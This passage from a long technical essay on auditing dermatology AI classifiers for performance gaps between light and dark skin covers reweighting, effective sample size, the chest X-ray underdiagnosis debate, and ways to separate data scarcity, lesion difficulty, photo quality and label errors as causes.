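The three classifiers date from 2020 or earlier, and models have since improved, so the size of the gaps that Daneshjou and colleagues found is a poor guide to current products. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reported a comparison on other images in which a first-generation neural network had an accuracy of 56.7%, below every group of human readers. A newer model had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 at separating benign from malignant lesions, against 0.65 for the humans.

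Few results by skin tone exist for newer models on the Stanford images, and those measure something else. In *Trustworthy and Fair SkinGPT-R1 for Democratizing Dermatological Reasoning across Diverse Ethnicities*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested a model that writes out its reasoning before giving a diagnosis. The model estimates the patient's skin tone from the image and uses the estimate to choose which of its specialized components to apply. On the Stanford images, its accuracy was 7.1% in its worst skin-tone group. LLaVA-Med, a general medical model, scored 1.4% on skin types V and VI.

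Shen and colleagues describe this as a fivefold improvement. In a group of about 200 images, that means roughly 15 correct diagnoses instead of three. Naming the exact disease is far harder than separating benign from malignant lesions, so we can't compare these figures with the ROC-AUCs from 2022. Accuracy in naming the disease also depends heavily on how many rare diseases a group contains, and the Stanford set has more of them on dark skin.

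On a subset of Fitzpatrick 17k limited to ten common disease categories, SkinGPT-R1 did worst on the lightest skin, scoring 41.4% on type I and about 55% on types V and VI. MedGemma 1.5, a general medical model, and GPT-4o mini, a general-purpose model, scored between 26% and 31% on types V and VI. Newer models need not do worst on dark skin, but these numbers don't show whether one would miss more cancers on dark skin.

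*Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, a systematic review, pooled studies of skin-lesion models and found that ROC-AUC was 0.07 lower on darker skin. Uneven prevalence alone can't produce that gap if the model doesn't use skin tone, but differences in the kinds of lesion could.

### Weighting one group to look like the other

Most auditors will have an ordinary test set in which the groups differ in both prevalence and diagnosis. They can still compare like with like by weighting the lesions. Divide the lesions into categories, such as diagnoses, and give each lesion on darker skin the weight

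w = share of lighter-skin lesions in its category / share of darker-skin lesions in its category

The next step is to calculate the performance measure for darker skin with each lesion counted w times. The result estimates how the classifier would do on darker skin if the lesions there had the same mix as on lighter skin.

With only two categories, malignant and benign, the weights equalize only prevalence. If 10% of lesions on lighter skin and 1% on darker skin are malignant, each cancer on darker skin gets a weight of 0.10 / 0.01 = 10, and each benign lesion gets 0.90 / 0.99 = 0.91. If the classifier correctly flagged 9 cancers on darker skin and wrongly flagged 198 benign lesions, the weighted counts are 90 and 180. Precision rises from 4.3% to 33%, which is the precision a classifier with the same sensitivity and specificity would have on lighter skin.

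Sensitivity doesn't change with those weights, because every cancer gets the same one. To adjust it, the auditor has to weight the cancers by type. The Stanford counts give a worked example with two categories, common and uncommon. A common cancer on dark skin gets a weight of (42/49) / (16/48) = 2.57, and an uncommon one gets (7/49) / (32/48) = 0.21. ModelDerm caught four common and two uncommon cancers on dark skin, so its weighted sensitivity is:

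(4 × 2.57 + 2 × 0.21) / (16 × 2.57 + 32 × 0.21) = 10.7 / 48 = 22%

ModelDerm's sensitivity on light skin was 41%, so the gap shrinks from 28 percentage points to 18. The auditor can also weight in the other direction, estimating what ModelDerm's sensitivity on light skin would have been with the mix of cancers found on dark skin.

| Gap in sensitivity, in percentage points | Unweighted | Dark-skin cancers weighted to the light-skin mix | Light-skin cancers weighted to the dark-skin mix |
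|---|---|---|---|
| ModelDerm | 28 | 18 | 12 |
| DeepDerm | 46 | 40 | 39 |
| Dermatologists | 44 | 26 | 10 |

The mix of common and uncommon cancers accounts for between a third and nearly three-fifths of ModelDerm's gap, but only about a seventh of DeepDerm's, so DeepDerm's failure on dark skin is hard to attribute to rare diseases. For the dermatologists, the share depends so much on the direction of the weighting that it would be unwise to quote either figure alone.

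Resampling serves the same purpose as weighting. The auditor draws lesions at random from the test set, with replacement, using probabilities chosen to give the new set the desired mix. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection* (2021) used this method on chest X-rays to even out race, age and prevalence. A resampled set holds no more information than the original, however large it is, because it repeats the same patients.

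Rikhye, Loh and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the AI generalisation gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences*, show how much the mix of diseases can affect a dermatology model's accuracy. They tested a model on 2,500 cases from 22 clinics in the San Francisco Bay Area, some photographed by clinicians and some by patients. They counted an answer as correct if the right condition was among the model's top three. When they resampled both sets to match the mix of conditions in the model's development data, its accuracy on the patients' photographs rose from 71% to 79%, compared with 84% on the clinicians' photographs. Errors were associated with certain categories of condition, not with demographic factors.

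The same resampling widened the gap for dermatologists. Their scores went from 79% on clinicians' photographs and 87% on patients' to 77% and 89%. Equalizing the mix of diseases can uncover a gap as well as remove one, so an auditor who adjusts only when the first result looks bad will get a biased answer.

### When the groups barely overlap

Weighting fails when the two groups have few lesions of the same kind. Suppose a test set has 20 melanomas on dark skin, 18 acral and two on the back, and 200 on light skin, four acral and 196 on the back. To match the light-skin mix, each back melanoma on dark skin needs a weight of 0.98 / 0.10 = 9.8, while each acral one gets 0.02. The two back melanomas then carry 98% of the total weight, so the classifier's weighted sensitivity on dark skin is at least 98% if it detects both and at most 2% if it misses both.

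A standard formula converts a set of weights into an effective sample size:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

The 20 melanomas on dark skin have an effective sample size of about 2 after weighting. Weighting the 200 light-skin melanomas to the dark-skin mix gives an effective sample size of about 5, because the result then depends almost entirely on the four acral ones. In the Stanford example, the effective sample size is 21 for the 48 cancers on dark skin and, weighting in the other direction, 15 for the 49 on light skin. An auditor should report the effective sample size next to every weighted result. Weighting cannot make up for a category that is missing from one group.

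One solution is to compare only the kinds of lesion that both groups have in reasonable numbers, which Pfohl and colleagues describe as mapping the data to a region of shared overlap. This comparison is sound, but it may leave out the cancers that matter most on dark skin. In the example, it would compare melanomas on the back and give almost no information about the other 90% of dark-skinned patients with melanoma.

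Matching images on more categories makes the comparison closer but leaves fewer images with a counterpart in the other group. If an auditor matched on everything visible in the image, that would include the skin itself, and hardly any image of dark skin would have a counterpart on light skin. Pfohl and colleagues show that when the inputs separate the groups almost completely, controlling for the inputs can account for any performance gap. An auditor using such a test would therefore find no bias in any classifier, however badly it performed.

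### What a weighted comparison can establish

Pfohl and colleagues also turn weighting into a formal test. They weight the whole test population so that it has the same mix as one group, then subtract the weighted result from that group's actual result:

T = performance in the group − performance in the whole population, weighted to the group's mix

If T is close to zero, the variable used for the weights accounts for the gap. If T is clearly different from zero, something else contributes to the gap.

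The result depends on which variable is used for weighting. Weighting by diagnosis (here, malignant or benign) makes T zero if the groups differ only in prevalence and the classifier doesn't use group membership. In Pfohl and colleagues' simulations, T was generally not zero under other conditions. A gap in sensitivity or ROC-AUC that remains after weighting is therefore evidence against the explanation that cancer is simply rarer on darker skin. The gap alone can't be used to tell whether the lesions look different, the classifier uses skin tone as a clue, or the classifier learned poorly from images of dark skin.

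A T of zero is also easy to misread, because the model may still be at fault. A classifier might miss every acral melanoma, on any skin, because its developers trained it on moles from backs and forearms. Weighting by body site would remove its gap between skin tones, since it misses acral melanomas equally in both groups. But a larger share of the melanomas on dark skin are acral, so the classifier would still miss a larger share of the cancers there. Better training might fix this. Pfohl and colleagues warn that weighted evaluations can't separate errors due to a badly fitted model from errors that even the best model would make. They recommend reporting the weighted results alongside the unweighted ones.

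This applies to ModelDerm. Attributing up to three-fifths of its gap to rare cancers shows where the missed cancers are, but doesn't excuse missing them.

### Testing which part of the data differs

Before choosing weights, the auditor needs to know what differs between the groups. Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022) developed tests for this in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, after a skin-disease model that had seemed fair proved unfair on data from another country. They trained the model on 12,024 cases from a service in two US states that diagnoses patients remotely from photographs. Its accuracy differed between age groups by at most 1.05 percentage points on other US cases, but by as much as 12.86 points on 1,843 cases from Colombia.

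The researchers drew a simple causal diagram in which age and sex affect which condition a patient has, and all three affect the image. They then asked of each part in turn whether it differed between the two countries by more than its causes could explain:

| Question | Adjustment | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Do the patients differ? | None | Yes. The median age was 40 in the US and 44 in Colombia, while the sexes were well matched |
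| Do the conditions differ? | Weighted to equal age and sex | Yes, for three of 27 categories |
| Do the images differ? | Weighted to equal age, sex and condition | Yes |

Among women over 65, for example, the US data had more eczema and psoriasis, while the Colombian data had more actinic keratosis and seborrheic dermatitis. Women in the same age group with seborrheic keratosis, a harmless growth, had a median of three photographs per case in the US and five in Colombia. Images have too many pixels to compare directly, so for the last question the researchers compared the outputs of a model trained on the US images.

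Because all three parts differ, we shouldn't expect any single correction to restore the original fairness. In a second case from the same paper, Schrouff and colleagues adjusted a model that predicts long stays in intensive care so that its error rates were equal across age groups in general units. The accuracy gap between age groups fell from 7 points to 0.8 in those units, but in specialist cardiac units it rose to 11.4.

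An auditor can adapt the method by comparing skin tones instead of countries. The auditor would first compare age, sex and clinic between the groups, then the share of cancers among patients of the same age and sex, and then the types and sites of those cancers. The final step, comparing the images, needs more care than it did in Schrouff and colleagues' study. Images of light and dark skin differ by definition, so a positive result would be expected and wouldn't show that the lesions themselves look different.

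When Schrouff and colleagues split one dataset at random and compared the halves, the tests raised a false alarm about 5% of the time, as they should. But like any comparison with few cancers, the tests can easily miss a real difference when the sample is small, so finding no difference does not justify skipping the weighting. They also cannot detect differences in something nobody recorded, such as how long a patient waited before seeing a doctor.

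### The dispute over chest X-rays

Researchers have argued over these same issues at length in chest X-ray classification. Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, trained models on three large public collections of chest X-rays, totaling 707,626 images. They measured how often the models gave the label "no finding", meaning that the X-ray shows no disease, to patients who had a disease, and called this the underdiagnosis rate.

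In the collection that recorded race and insurance, the rate was higher for women, Black and Hispanic patients, patients under 20, and patients on Medicaid, the US insurance program for people with low incomes. It was often higher still for patients who belonged to two of these groups at once. The researchers concluded that the models were biased against patients whom the health system already serves badly.

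The researchers anticipated the objection that the models were simply less accurate for these groups. If so, the models should also have wrongly labelled healthy patients in these groups as ill more often. They did so less often, which the researchers saw as evidence of selective underdiagnosis. This result rules out random error, but a shifted cut-off would produce the same pattern, and a model's cut-off can shift because disease really is rarer in a group.

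Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) pressed this point in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*. In one of the collections, 9% of X-rays from Black women over 40 were labelled "no finding", against 21% from Black women under 40. For white women, the figures were 7% and 15%. They argued that with differences this large, a single threshold for everyone should be expected to give unequal error rates. If a model can detect age from an X-ray, favoring "no finding" for younger patients is statistically justified, but the model will then miss more of the disease those patients do have.

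Bernhardt and colleagues also argued that errors in the labels can distort the comparison. If doctors overlook disease in one group, and both the training and test labels repeat the mistake, a model that has learned to overlook the same disease will look fair because it agrees with the labels, while a model that detects the disease will look biased. Software had also extracted the labels from radiologists' reports, and in one collection its "no finding" labels agreed only moderately with those of radiologists (an F1 of 0.76). Bernhardt and colleagues argued that the study couldn't establish whether the models were fair, without claiming that they were.

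A second letter, *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias* (Mukherjee, Shen and Liu, 2022), argued that researchers must account for confounding factors before they attribute a difference to a group, according to the summary in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026). A reply in the same journal addressed both letters.

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had already answered some of the criticism in the original paper. They acknowledged that their labels might contain doctors' biases and warned that a model trained on such labels could amplify them. They also opposed setting a separate threshold for each group, one of the remedies Bernhardt and colleagues list. Small groups have too few patients to set a threshold reliably, intersecting groups multiply the number of thresholds, and the boundaries of racial groups are unclear. Equalizing both error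 rates may also require deliberately making the model worse for some patients.

The critics' argument about age and prevalence seems stronger to me than their argument about labels, because overlooked disease would shift the results in the opposite direction.

A fair model that spotted disease the labels had missed would seem to overdiagnose the neglected groups, but these models seemed to underdiagnose them. The original paper also partly supports the critics. Patients whose disease was missed were more likely than other patients to have a lung lesion and less likely to have fluid around the lungs, so some diseases are harder to detect, and a group's mix of diseases will affect its error rate.

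Later work has moved toward matched comparisons. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* reports that resampling the test sets to equalize race, age and prevalence reduced some of the differences in error rates, and that another team reduced a gap between racial groups by setting separate thresholds for different X-ray views. Newer models still have gaps. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* found that the underdiagnosis rate differed by about 20 percentage points between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40.

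*Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* goes further than the earlier studies by comparing groups within one hospital, one X-ray view and one age band. The equivalent comparison for a skin-lesion classifier would be between light and dark skin within one clinic, one body site and one diagnosis. This would require far more cancers on dark skin than the 48 in the Stanford set.

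## Finding the cause of a gap that remains

A gap that remains when prevalence and lesion mix are equal has several possible causes. The developers may have had too few images of darker skin to train on, or malignant and benign lesions may look more alike on darker skin. The photographs may also be worse, or the training labels wrong more often. Pham and colleagues, who searched the dermoscopy literature up to September 2026, found it difficult to tell whether apparent differences between skin tones came from pigmentation, lesion mix, body site, image capture or sampling. Most experiments that could separate these causes involve retraining the classifier, so an outside auditor will usually need the developer's help.

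### How a rare disease produces a weak model

When a disease is rare in some group, clinics collect few images of it from that group, and a classifier trained on those images may perform poorly on them. Matching the test set doesn't remove this effect, because it changes only the images used for testing.

A training set can contain very few melanomas from Black patients. ADAE is an open-source melanoma classifier that won an international competition in 2020. *Prospective multicenter study using artificial intelligence to improve dermoscopic melanoma diagnosis* (Heinlein, Maron and colleagues, 2024) reports that its training data contained 58,457 lesions, of which 5,106 were melanomas. If Black patients supplied 0.3% of those melanomas, as they did in the large US registry study, about 15 would be theirs. Nobody knows the real number, because the image archive doesn't record race.

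The rarity of skin cancer on dark skin can explain a shortage of cancer images, but not a shortage of images of benign lesions. In *Skin Cancer Machine Learning Model Tone Bias*, Pope, Hassanuzzaman and colleagues (2024) found that 3,623 of about 81,000 images in the ISIC archive had a recorded Fitzpatrick type, and none of those was type V or VI. Yet benign lesions on dark skin are easy to find: in one study discussed below, 249 came from the hands, feet and nails alone of 100 Black patients. If an archive has almost no images of them, the likely reason is where its contributors work and whom they photograph.

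Researchers can get more images of conditions that are rare in darker skin by changing how they collect images. Weir and colleagues, for example, recruited 64 patients evenly across the six skin types, and the ISIC Archive's *MSKCC Skin Tone Labeling Dataset* holds 4,879 images of them. But the lesions on which they ran a classifier included no cancers, so recruiting evenly across skin types helps mostly with benign lesions. To find cancers, researchers have to start from the diagnosis, as the Stanford team did when it searched ten years of biopsies.

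Restrictions on a product's use can also keep images scarce. Thomas and colleagues note that DERM, the classifier used at two British hospitals, excludes lesions on the palms, on the soles and under the nails, where patients with darker skin are most likely to develop melanoma. The exclusion is reasonable because nobody has validated the tool on those sites, but a service that turns these lesions away collects no images of them.

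### Telling scarcity from difficulty

A classifier usually improves quickly with its first training images and then levels off. If the gap comes from having too few training images of dark skin, adding more should raise performance there to the level on light skin. If lesions are harder to tell apart on dark skin, performance there should level off below that. The table shows both cases with made-up numbers, for a classifier whose ROC-AUC on light skin is close to 0.92.

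| Training images of dark skin | ROC-AUC on dark skin if images are scarce | ROC-AUC on dark skin if lesions are harder |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 400 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| 1,600 | 0.87 | 0.78 |

(The second column is 0.92 − 2/√n and the third is 0.80 − 0.8/√n, where n is the number of images.)

With 100 images, the two cases give the same result, so a single training run can't distinguish them. The developer has to train the model several times with different numbers of images and look at the trend.

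If there are no more images of dark skin to add, the developer can remove images of light skin instead. Suppose 100 images of dark skin are available. The developer trains one model on those and another on 100 comparable images of light skin, then tests each model on the skin tone it was trained on. If the two do equally badly, the shortage of dark-skin images is enough to explain the original gap. If the light-skin model is still clearly better, something else must be contributing.

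### Training on equal numbers of images

Aggarwal (2021), in *Performance of Artificial Intelligence Imaging Models in Detecting Dermatological Manifestations*, trained one model on 150 images of lighter skin (types I–III) and another on 150 images of darker skin (types IV and V). Each set contained 75 melanomas and 75 basal cell carcinomas, which the models had to tell apart. Both models started from a network already trained on 1.2 million other images, and the new training changed only its final layer.

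The model for lighter skin did better on every measure, but the test sets had only 30 images each. It recognized 9 of 15 melanomas and 8 of 15 basal cell carcinomas, while the model for darker skin recognized 8 and 7, a total difference of two images. A 95% confidence interval for the gap in accuracy runs from about 19 percentage points in favor of darker skin to 32 in favor of lighter skin. Reliably detecting a gap of the observed size would take about 870 test images per group. The paper's ROC-AUC figures for darker skin are also inconsistent, since the text gives an average of 0.500 but the two values in the table average 0.55.

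Aggarwal concluded that developers would need more images of darker skin than of lighter skin to get equal performance, perhaps because diseases vary more in appearance on darker skin or stand out less from it. Dowie's review, *Exploring the Diagnostic Capability of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology* (2025), draws a similar conclusion from the experiment. The conclusion may be true, but the experiment is weak evidence for it, because the model for lighter skin got only 17 of 30 images right, and guessing would get about 15. Neither model had learned the task well enough to show which group was harder.

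A more recent experiment got the opposite result. Shah, Sankhe and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Skin Tone Label Granularity on the Performance and Fairness*, combined images from the Stanford set and Fitzpatrick 17k and trained models to separate malignant from benign lesions. Every model learned from 165 images, about half of them malignant, and the researchers tested it on 50 images from each skin-type group. They repeated the whole process 20 times with different random splits. The average ROC-AUCs were:

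| Trained on | Tested on types I–II | Tested on types III–IV | Tested on types V–VI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal mix of all three groups | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Types I–II only | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Types III–IV only | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Types V–VI only | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.93 |

We can use the second and fourth rows to separate the effect of training from the difficulty of the test images. The model trained on the lightest skin scored 0.01 higher on the darkest skin than on the lightest, and the model trained on the darkest skin scored 0.14 higher. The choice of training images changed the gap by 0.13. Averaging the two gaps cancels out the advantage of being tested on the skin tone used in training. The average score is still about 0.075 higher on the darkest skin, so the lesions on dark skin were apparently easier to classify in this test set.

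That may not be true of skin cancer in general. All the cancers from Fitzpatrick 17k were basal cell or squamous cell carcinomas, and the researchers didn't match diagnoses across skin types. Near-duplicate images in Fitzpatrick 17k could also have raised the scores, as could combining the two collections, which supplied 135 and 81 of the images of types V–VI. If one supplied most of the cancers and the other most of the benign lesions, a model could have scored well by recognizing the style of photograph. Even so, Shah and colleagues' result deserves more weight than Aggarwal's, because their models clearly learned the task.

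Shah and colleagues also recommend separate models for each group, which reduced the difference between the best and worst groups from 0.10 to 0.06. However, they trained every model on 165 images, so each separate model had about three times as many images of its own group as the mixed model did. A developer with a real archive could train on all of it and then fine-tune for each group, and separate models might then help less. Separate models also require knowing the patient's skin type.

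The effect of training on one group can vary by disease. *Improving dermatology classifiers across populations using images generated by large diffusion models* (2022) reports on models trained only on types I–II. For neutrophilic dermatoses, a group of inflammatory conditions, accuracy was 31.1% on types III–IV and 24.3% on types V–VI, as we would expect if unfamiliar skin caused the errors. For psoriasis, accuracy instead rose from 49.5% on types III–IV to 75.3% on types V–VI. Averaging over diseases could hide both results, so an auditor should check each main diagnosis separately.

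### A training-mix experiment with no clear gap in skill

Pope and colleagues concluded that an uneven training mix did not cause their classifier's bias. They trained one network on their 3,623 images, 83% of which showed light skin, and another on about 500 images with equal numbers of light and dark. "Dark" here meant types III and IV, because the archive had nothing darker. For each network, they divided the share of dark-skin images it flagged by the share of light-skin images it flagged. The ratios were 0.58 and 0.68, both below the 0.8 they took as the minimum for a fair model.

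This ratio depends heavily on base rates. In the first network's test images, 14% of the lesions on dark skin and 27% of those on light skin were malignant. A perfect classifier would flag exactly those lesions, and its ratio would be 0.53, so it would look more biased than the actual network. On the second network's test images, a perfect classifier would have a ratio of 0.52.

The published counts allow a better comparison. The last column below combines sensitivity and specificity into the distance between the average malignant and benign scores, in standard deviations. Each pair gives the value for light skin first.

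| Training mix | Sensitivity | Specificity | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven | 65%, 56% | 86%, 91% | 1.49, 1.46 |
| Equal numbers of light and dark | 73%, 58% | 69%, 76% | 1.09, 0.93 |

Both networks had lower sensitivity and higher specificity on dark skin, and the distances differed little. This looks like a shifted cut-off, with little or no loss of skill that the training mix could have caused. Balancing the images by skin tone also left 58% of lesions on light skin malignant, against 30% on dark skin, so the second network could still have learned to treat darker skin as a sign of low risk. But the two test sets had only 27 and 24 cancers on dark skin, so chance could explain both gaps in sensitivity.

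The experiment also changed the mix and the number of training images at the same time. Balancing the data cut the number by more than 80%, and accuracy fell from 83% to 72%. To isolate the effect of the mix, the researchers would have had to compare the second network with one trained on about 500 images in the original proportions.

### Doctors also do worse on dark skin

If doctors have the same trouble as the classifier, that does not by itself show that the difficulty lies in the image. In *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones*, Groh, Badri and Daneshjou (2024) showed doctors from 39 countries a selection from 364 images of 46 skin diseases. The 389 dermatologists were 38% accurate and the 459 primary care physicians were 19% accurate. Both groups scored four percentage points lower on dark skin, a much larger proportional loss for the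 primary care physicians.

Most of the images showed inflammatory diseases, so the study provides little direct evidence about moles and melanomas. One exception was cutaneous T-cell lymphoma, a rare cancer that can look like an inflammatory disease. According to MIT News' *Doctors have more difficulty diagnosing disease when looking at images*, dermatologists were less likely to refer this cancer for biopsy on dark skin, and more likely to refer harmless conditions there. Because both kinds of error were more common on dark skin, a stricter threshold for referral can't be the whole explanation.

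These results don't prove that images of dark skin contain less information, because doctors and classifiers may have learned from similarly unbalanced examples. MIT News notes that dermatology textbooks mostly show light skin and that some doctors may have treated few patients with dark skin. A score is only a lower bound on the useful information in an image, since a better-trained reader might find more. In the Stanford study, for example, a fine-tuned classifier reached a ROC-AUC of 0.74 on dark skin, compared with 0.62 for the dermatologists.

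Groh and colleagues trained their own classifier on about 30,000 images to choose among eight diseases and "other". Its overall accuracy was about 47%, and it was equally accurate on light and dark skin. We can't compare its accuracy directly with the doctors' because they had the harder task of naming any disease. But its equal accuracy on both skin tones suggests that at least some of the doctors' difficulty came from the doctors and not the images. It doesn't show that the best possible classifier would do equally well on both.

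Testing doctors who have spent years treating patients with dark skin would be more informative. If they did equally well on both skin tones, the images could not be the reason other doctors did worse on dark skin. If they also did worse on dark skin, that would strengthen the case that the lesions are harder to diagnose there, though a classifier might still pick up signs that the doctors missed.

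The researchers also tested whether AI could help the doctors. They used the 47% classifier and a second version whose accuracy they had artificially raised to 84%. Both versions were equally accurate on light and dark skin. AI assistance improved the accuracy of dermatologists and primary care physicians by more than a third. Dermatologists gained about equally on both skin tones, but primary care physicians gained more on light skin, so their accuracy gap between skin tones widened. Groh suggests that primary care physicians may know too little about how diseases look on different skin to tell which suggestions to rule out.

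A classifier that performs equally well on light and dark skin can therefore still widen the gap in the diagnoses patients receive. An auditor who wants to know what happens to patients has to test the doctor and the software together, but that test can't show whether the software is at fault.

### Benign lesions on Black patients' hands and feet

Mitre, Hosein and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatoscopic features and potential pitfalls of artificial intelligence–based analysis*, studied 249 benign pigmented lesions from 100 Black patients, all on the hands, feet or nails. They ran the classifier ADAE with its threshold set for 95% sensitivity to melanoma. Ivanovic and colleagues report that it cleared only 4.3% of the lesions on palms and soles, 1.4% of those on the backs of the hands and feet, and none of those on nails. Its specificity in a mostly white cohort had been 37.4%.

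Ivanovic and colleagues call this the most clinically urgent finding in their review and attribute it to bias in the training data. A tool that flags nearly every harmless spot is useless for these patients. But the comparison changes both skin tone and body site, so we can't tell from these figures alone which is responsible.

Heinlein and colleagues tested the same classifier at eight German hospitals, where only six of 1,716 patients had skin type V or VI, so their results show the effect of body site with skin tone nearly constant. ADAE cleared 67% of all benign lesions but only 39% (7 of 18) of those on palms and soles. The odds of clearing a benign lesion were about 3.2 times lower on palms and soles.

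Applying the same reduction to the 37.4% from the mostly white cohort gives an expected specificity of about 16% on palms and soles. This estimate is based on only 18 benign lesions, so the plausible range is about 7% to 33%. The 4.3% in Black patients is below that range. Body site probably explains a large part of the drop, with skin tone or some other difference between the studies explaining the rest. The calculation is rough because the studies used different thresholds and may have selected their lesions differently.

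The result for the backs of the hands and feet points toward skin tone, as do the earlier audits in which darkening the background raised the melanoma score. The backs of the hands don't have the ridged skin of the palms, and in Black people they are usually much darker than the palms. If ridged skin were the whole problem, the classifier should have done better on the backs, but it did slightly worse. However, the difference between 4.3% and 1.4% could amount to just a few lesions.

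Site and skin tone may also interact. On palms and soles, dermatologists look for the parallel ridge pattern, pigment that follows the skin's raised ridges. A review of 41 studies found it in 79.6% of acral melanomas and 0.6% of benign acral moles, according to HealthDay's *Dermoscopic patterns identified for acral lentiginous melanoma*, which makes it about 130 times as common in melanomas. But harmless pigmentation in Black people can also show the pattern, according to The Hospitalist. If it appeared in 10% of their benign lesions (an invented figure), it would be only eight times as common in melanomas. Some lesions on Black patients' palms and soles may therefore be harder to classify, for doctors as well as software.

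Because all the lesions were benign, the study can't show whether ADAE would give melanomas on the same sites higher scores. If it did, a higher threshold for hands and feet would remove many false alarms without missing many cancers. In the German study, ADAE's ROC-AUC was 0.80 on palms and soles, compared with 0.92 overall, so it could still rank lesions there to some extent.

To separate the two causes, researchers would need results for benign lesions from other parts of Black patients' bodies, such as the back and arms, and from white patients' palms and soles. They would have to use the same threshold and select the lesions in the same way. The rarity of melanoma would not prevent this study, because it needs only benign lesions.

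### Worse photographs

The type of phone can affect a classifier's sensitivity. Ivanovic and colleagues describe a Dutch study of a skin-cancer app in which sensitivity was 91% on iPhones and 83% on Android phones. If 80% of the photographs of cancers on lighter skin came from iPhones, but only 40% of those on darker skin did, phone type alone would produce a sensitivity gap of about three percentage points. The most it could produce is eight points, if all the lighter-skin photographs came from iPhones and all the darker-skin ones from Android phones. An auditor can do the same calculation for any recorded feature of the photographs, such as the camera or the clinic.

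Photographing the same lesions in several ways is a more direct test. In the German study, dermatologists took six dermoscopic images of each lesion, changing the angle, position and lighting mode, and the researchers combined the six scores. An auditor could do this for both skin tones and check how much each lesion's scores vary. If scores vary more on dark skin, and combining better photographs closes the gap, poor photography is the likely cause. If the patients can't be photographed again, the auditor can darken or blur the photographs of light skin to match those of dark skin and check whether the classifier then does as badly on them.

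Without such a test, researchers can easily blame the camera for a gap that has another cause. Dowie describes a Ugandan study in which an app was 17% accurate on type VI skin, whereas its training results showed 69.9% accuracy on lighter skin. The Ugandan researchers stressed the need for high-quality images. But the two figures come from different patients and settings, and the app's accuracy in Uganda ranged from 80% for dermatitis to zero for fungal infections, so a different mix of diseases could account for much of the gap.

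Low contrast is harder to attribute, because it can come from the photograph or from the lesion itself. Dowie also describes a study by Benčević and colleagues in which software outlined lesions less accurately on darker skin, possibly because the lesions stood out less. If better lighting or a dermatoscope makes the outline clear, the photograph was the problem. If the lesion is still hard to separate from the surrounding skin, we can reasonably say that the lesion itself is harder to assess.

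### Wrong labels in the training data

If doctors miss more cancers on dark skin, some of those cancers will be labelled "benign" in the training data. Jones and Glocker tested the effect of mislabelling across 11 combinations of a dataset and a patient trait. The errors tended to do more harm when a model could easily identify the group from the image.

For example, suppose a training set has 1,000 cancers, 20 of them on dark skin, and five of those 20 are mislabeled as benign. A model that can't detect skin tone learns one rule from all 1,000 cancers, so the five wrong labels lower its risk estimates by only about 0.5%. A model that can detect dark skin can learn a separate rule for it, from data in which a quarter of the cancers are labeled benign. It will then give a lesion with a true risk of 40% a score of about 30%.

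Separate rules can also harm the group whose labels are correct. In one of the chest X-ray datasets, mislabelling images of one sex also lowered accuracy for the other. Jones and Glocker think this happened because the model learned a separate rule for each sex, each from only part of the data.

If the errors are random, they lower every predicted risk on dark skin by the same proportion and leave the ranking of lesions roughly unchanged. Sensitivity falls and specificity rises, while ROC-AUC within the group stays about the same. We would expect the same pattern from a model that uses skin tone as a clue to risk. Real errors are unlikely to be random, because doctors presumably miss some kinds of cancer more than others. If they often mistake acral melanomas for bruises, the model may learn to do the same, which would lower its ROC-AUC on dark skin too.

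To test this explanation, the developer can retrain the model using only biopsy-confirmed diagnoses and see whether the gap shrinks. This also shrinks the training set, so the developer should compare the result with a model trained on a random selection of the same size and mix. Both models need a test set with reliable labels.

### Matching results to causes

The table is for comparisons that have already equalized prevalence and, as far as possible, the mix of lesions. More than one row can apply to the same classifier.

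| Result | Likely cause | What else to check |
|---|---|---|
| Performance on dark skin keeps improving as the developer adds images of it | Too few training images | Whether the new images also added new diseases or cameras |
| Models trained on equally small sets of light and dark skin do equally badly | Too few training images | Whether both are close to guessing |
| The gap reverses when the model trains only on dark skin | Training mix | Whether the test lesions are equally difficult |
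| The gap persists with equal numbers of images, and adding more no longer helps | Lesions that are harder to tell apart | Photographs and labels |
| Doctors and the classifier both do worse on dark skin | Unclear | Whether doctors with long experience of dark skin also do worse |
| Retaking the photographs with the same good equipment closes the gap | Worse photographs | Whether the lesions are the same |
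| Retraining on biopsy-confirmed labels closes the gap | Wrong training labels | Whether the change in the number or kind of images explains it |
| Sensitivity is lower and specificity higher on dark skin, with equal ROC-AUC | A shifted cut-off, from skin tone used as a clue or from cancers randomly labelled benign | Calibration against reliable labels |
| Specificity is very low at one body site on all skin tones | Too few images of that site, or harder lesions there | Whether it is lower still on dark skin |

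## Checking whether the recorded disease rates can be trusted

The argument that a classifier does worse on darker skin because cancer is rarer there depends on recorded cancer rates, which include only the cancers doctors find. Doctors find fewer when patients have trouble reaching a dermatologist and more when they often examine healthy people, though some of the extra melanomas would never have caused harm. Both errors probably exaggerate the difference in recorded rates between white and Black patients in US registries.

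### Patients who never reach a dermatologist

Places with more primary care doctors record more melanoma. *Impact of primary care provider density on detection and diagnosis* compared US counties from 2008 to 2012 and found 0.162 more melanoma diagnoses per 100,000 people for each additional primary care doctor per 100,000. By that estimate, 10% more primary care doctors in Los Angeles County would be associated with 116 more melanoma diagnoses a year, a rise of 5.5%. Public information matters too. According to Stanford Medicine's *Health disparities in melanoma diagnoses worry Stanford researchers* (2022), melanoma campaigns often neglect Black communities, which can give the false impression that Black people are not at risk of skin cancer.

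Poor access lowers the number of cancers in a registry, but it can push the malignant share of a clinic's photographs either way:

recorded odds of malignancy = true odds × (share of cancers that enter the data / share of benign lesions that enter the data)

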